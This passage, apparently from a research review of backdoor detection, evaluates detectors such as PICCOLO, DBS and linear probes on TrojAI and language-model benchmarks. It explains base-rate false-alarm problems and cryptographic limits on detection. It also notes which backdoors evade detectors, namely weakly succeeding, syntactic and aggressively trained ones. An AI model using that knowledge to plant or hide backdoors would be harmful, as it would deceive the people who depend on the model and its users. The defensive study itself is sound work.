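To find out which properties of a model affect detection, one test team trained decision trees to imitate 14 of the better detectors from the February 2021 image round. Changing the network design or the background photographs shifted detection accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. Backdoors were harder to detect in models with lower accuracy. The settings the team examined could have produced about 900 million different models, but the team had about 300.

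Another analysis looked for likely causes of the best detector's performance in that image round and in the text round of April 2021. In both rounds, it found a link to whether and how the organisers had trained the models to resist adversarial examples. The team had not expected this link and found it hard to explain, and the effect looked small in the image round.

The report gives figures for learning rate and epochs from the first round on large language models, where the researchers used linear probes. These are simple classifiers that use one layer's activations to predict whether the backdoor is active on a particular input. The correlation between a probe's best ROC-AUC and the learning rate was about 0.08. For the number of epochs, it was −0.08 or −0.12, depending on which clean text the researchers used for comparison. Neither setting seems to matter much, which appears to contradict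 Yan and colleagues.

The two results are compatible, however. A linear probe learns from inputs that contain the real trigger, so it avoids the trigger search that caused problems for PICCOLO and DBS. Correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits, and detection rates in the retests were often lower with either weaker or stronger training than with moderate training. For DBS on hate speech, the rates were 57%, 90% and 43% as training intensity increased. If the three intensities are coded as 1, 2 and 3, their correlation with the detection rate is only −0.29, even though the rate more than halves between moderate and aggressive training.

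In the same data, the probes' scores correlated strongly with the attack success rate, at about 0.8, but much of this apparent link came from the difference between two groups of models. The groups differed in where their training examples had placed the target response. The correlation was 0.48 within one group and −0.20 within the other.

### Backdoors that often fail

A trigger that works one time in five may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or reach many users. TrojAI had kept such weak backdoors out of its official rounds, so a test team ran the detectors on the models that NIST had rejected.

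In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model qualified only if, when the trigger was present, its answers had an F1 score above 0.75 for overlap with the attacker's intended answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The team used these rejected models to test every detector that had entered the round by March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors found weak backdoors almost as easily as strong ones.

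Language models gave a different result. The April 2024 round had required triggers to succeed more than 95% of the time, and the team found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that. It tested these models with the four detectors that had scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the official test. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop from a perfect score to chance. The detectors may have done worse because they had relied on triggers and responses that the official models had memorised.

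A high attack success rate did not guarantee detection either. After aggressive training, the sentence trigger in Yan and colleagues' hate speech models worked 100% of the time, yet DBS detected only a third of these models and the meta-classifier detected none. The attack success rate that nearly every paper reports is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a detector will find the backdoor.

### What a score is worth before a download

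Someone about to download a text classifier can use benchmark scores to choose between detectors if the benchmark's models are similar to the classifier in task, original pretrained model and likely type of trigger. A poor score is also useful, because a detector that fails on standard backdoors is unlikely to find unusual ones.

A detector's score measures how well it did on a collection of models whose builder chose the triggers and training settings. People who download a model rarely know how it was trained, so they can't use the score as the chance that their model is clean. An average can also hide large differences between types of trigger. DBS caught 60% of the moderately trained film-review models overall, but it caught 90% when the trigger was a rare word, 65% when it was a sentence and 25% when it was a sentence structure.

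Which detector ranks best also depends on the measure. In one TrojAI round, a team limited its detector to two output values, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, with an ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the round's highest ROC-AUC, 0.992. Someone deciding whether to accept a downloaded model needs two other measures, the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold the detector will use.

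### If one model in a hundred has a backdoor

Even those two numbers are not enough when backdoors are rare. The true share of backdoored models on public sites is unknown, but suppose that it is 1% and that a defender scans 10,000 models with PICCOLO. At its benchmark rates of 81% and 4%, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Clean | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |

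PICCOLO would flag 477 models, and 396 of them, or 83%, would be false alarms. In general, if h is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the share of models with a backdoor, then

share of false alarms among flagged models = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + hb]

The same detectors look very different as backdoors become rarer:

| Share of models with a backdoor | PICCOLO, false alarms among flags | DBS, false alarms among flags |
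|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 1% | 83% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.6% |

The meta-classifier may have the same problem, even though it wrongly flagged none of the benchmark's 70 clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of clean models would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample that small. With a 4% false alarm rate, the meta-classifier would also raise 396 false alarms in the scan, against 69 correct ones.

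If 1% of models have a backdoor, PICCOLO's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require a benchmark with about 365 clean models and no false alarms on any of them.

A model that PICCOLO flags is still worth examining more closely, because the flag raises its probability of having a backdoor from 1% to 17%.

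A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, 19 of the 9,523 models that pass have a backdoor, so passing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.2%. If the attackers' training resembles the conservative condition and PICCOLO catches only 40% of their models, as it did on hate speech, 60 backdoored models pass. With the false alarm rate still at 4%, passing then lowers the chance only to 0.6%. The meta-classifier caught none of the hate speech models after aggressive training, so a pass would have given the defender no evidence against such a backdoor.

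### A limit from cryptography

Wider benchmarks can't make detectors catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. If the defender can only query the model, they assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the defender sees all the weights and the training data, they assume that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard, and their proof covers only particular kinds of network with one hidden layer. The proofs aren't specific to text. The attacker also controls more than the training data, so the proofs don't settle whether ordinary poisoning can plant undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably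 leave detectable traces, because spectral signatures can find them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggered, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In tests with syntactic, stylistic and word-pattern triggers on four language models, the backdoored models separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an average accuracy of 79% to 90%, and the defender's reconstructions reached 80% to 88%. But the defender needs representative triggered examples, which someone about to download a model doesn't have. Kaneko also treats learning the rule as a separate problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.
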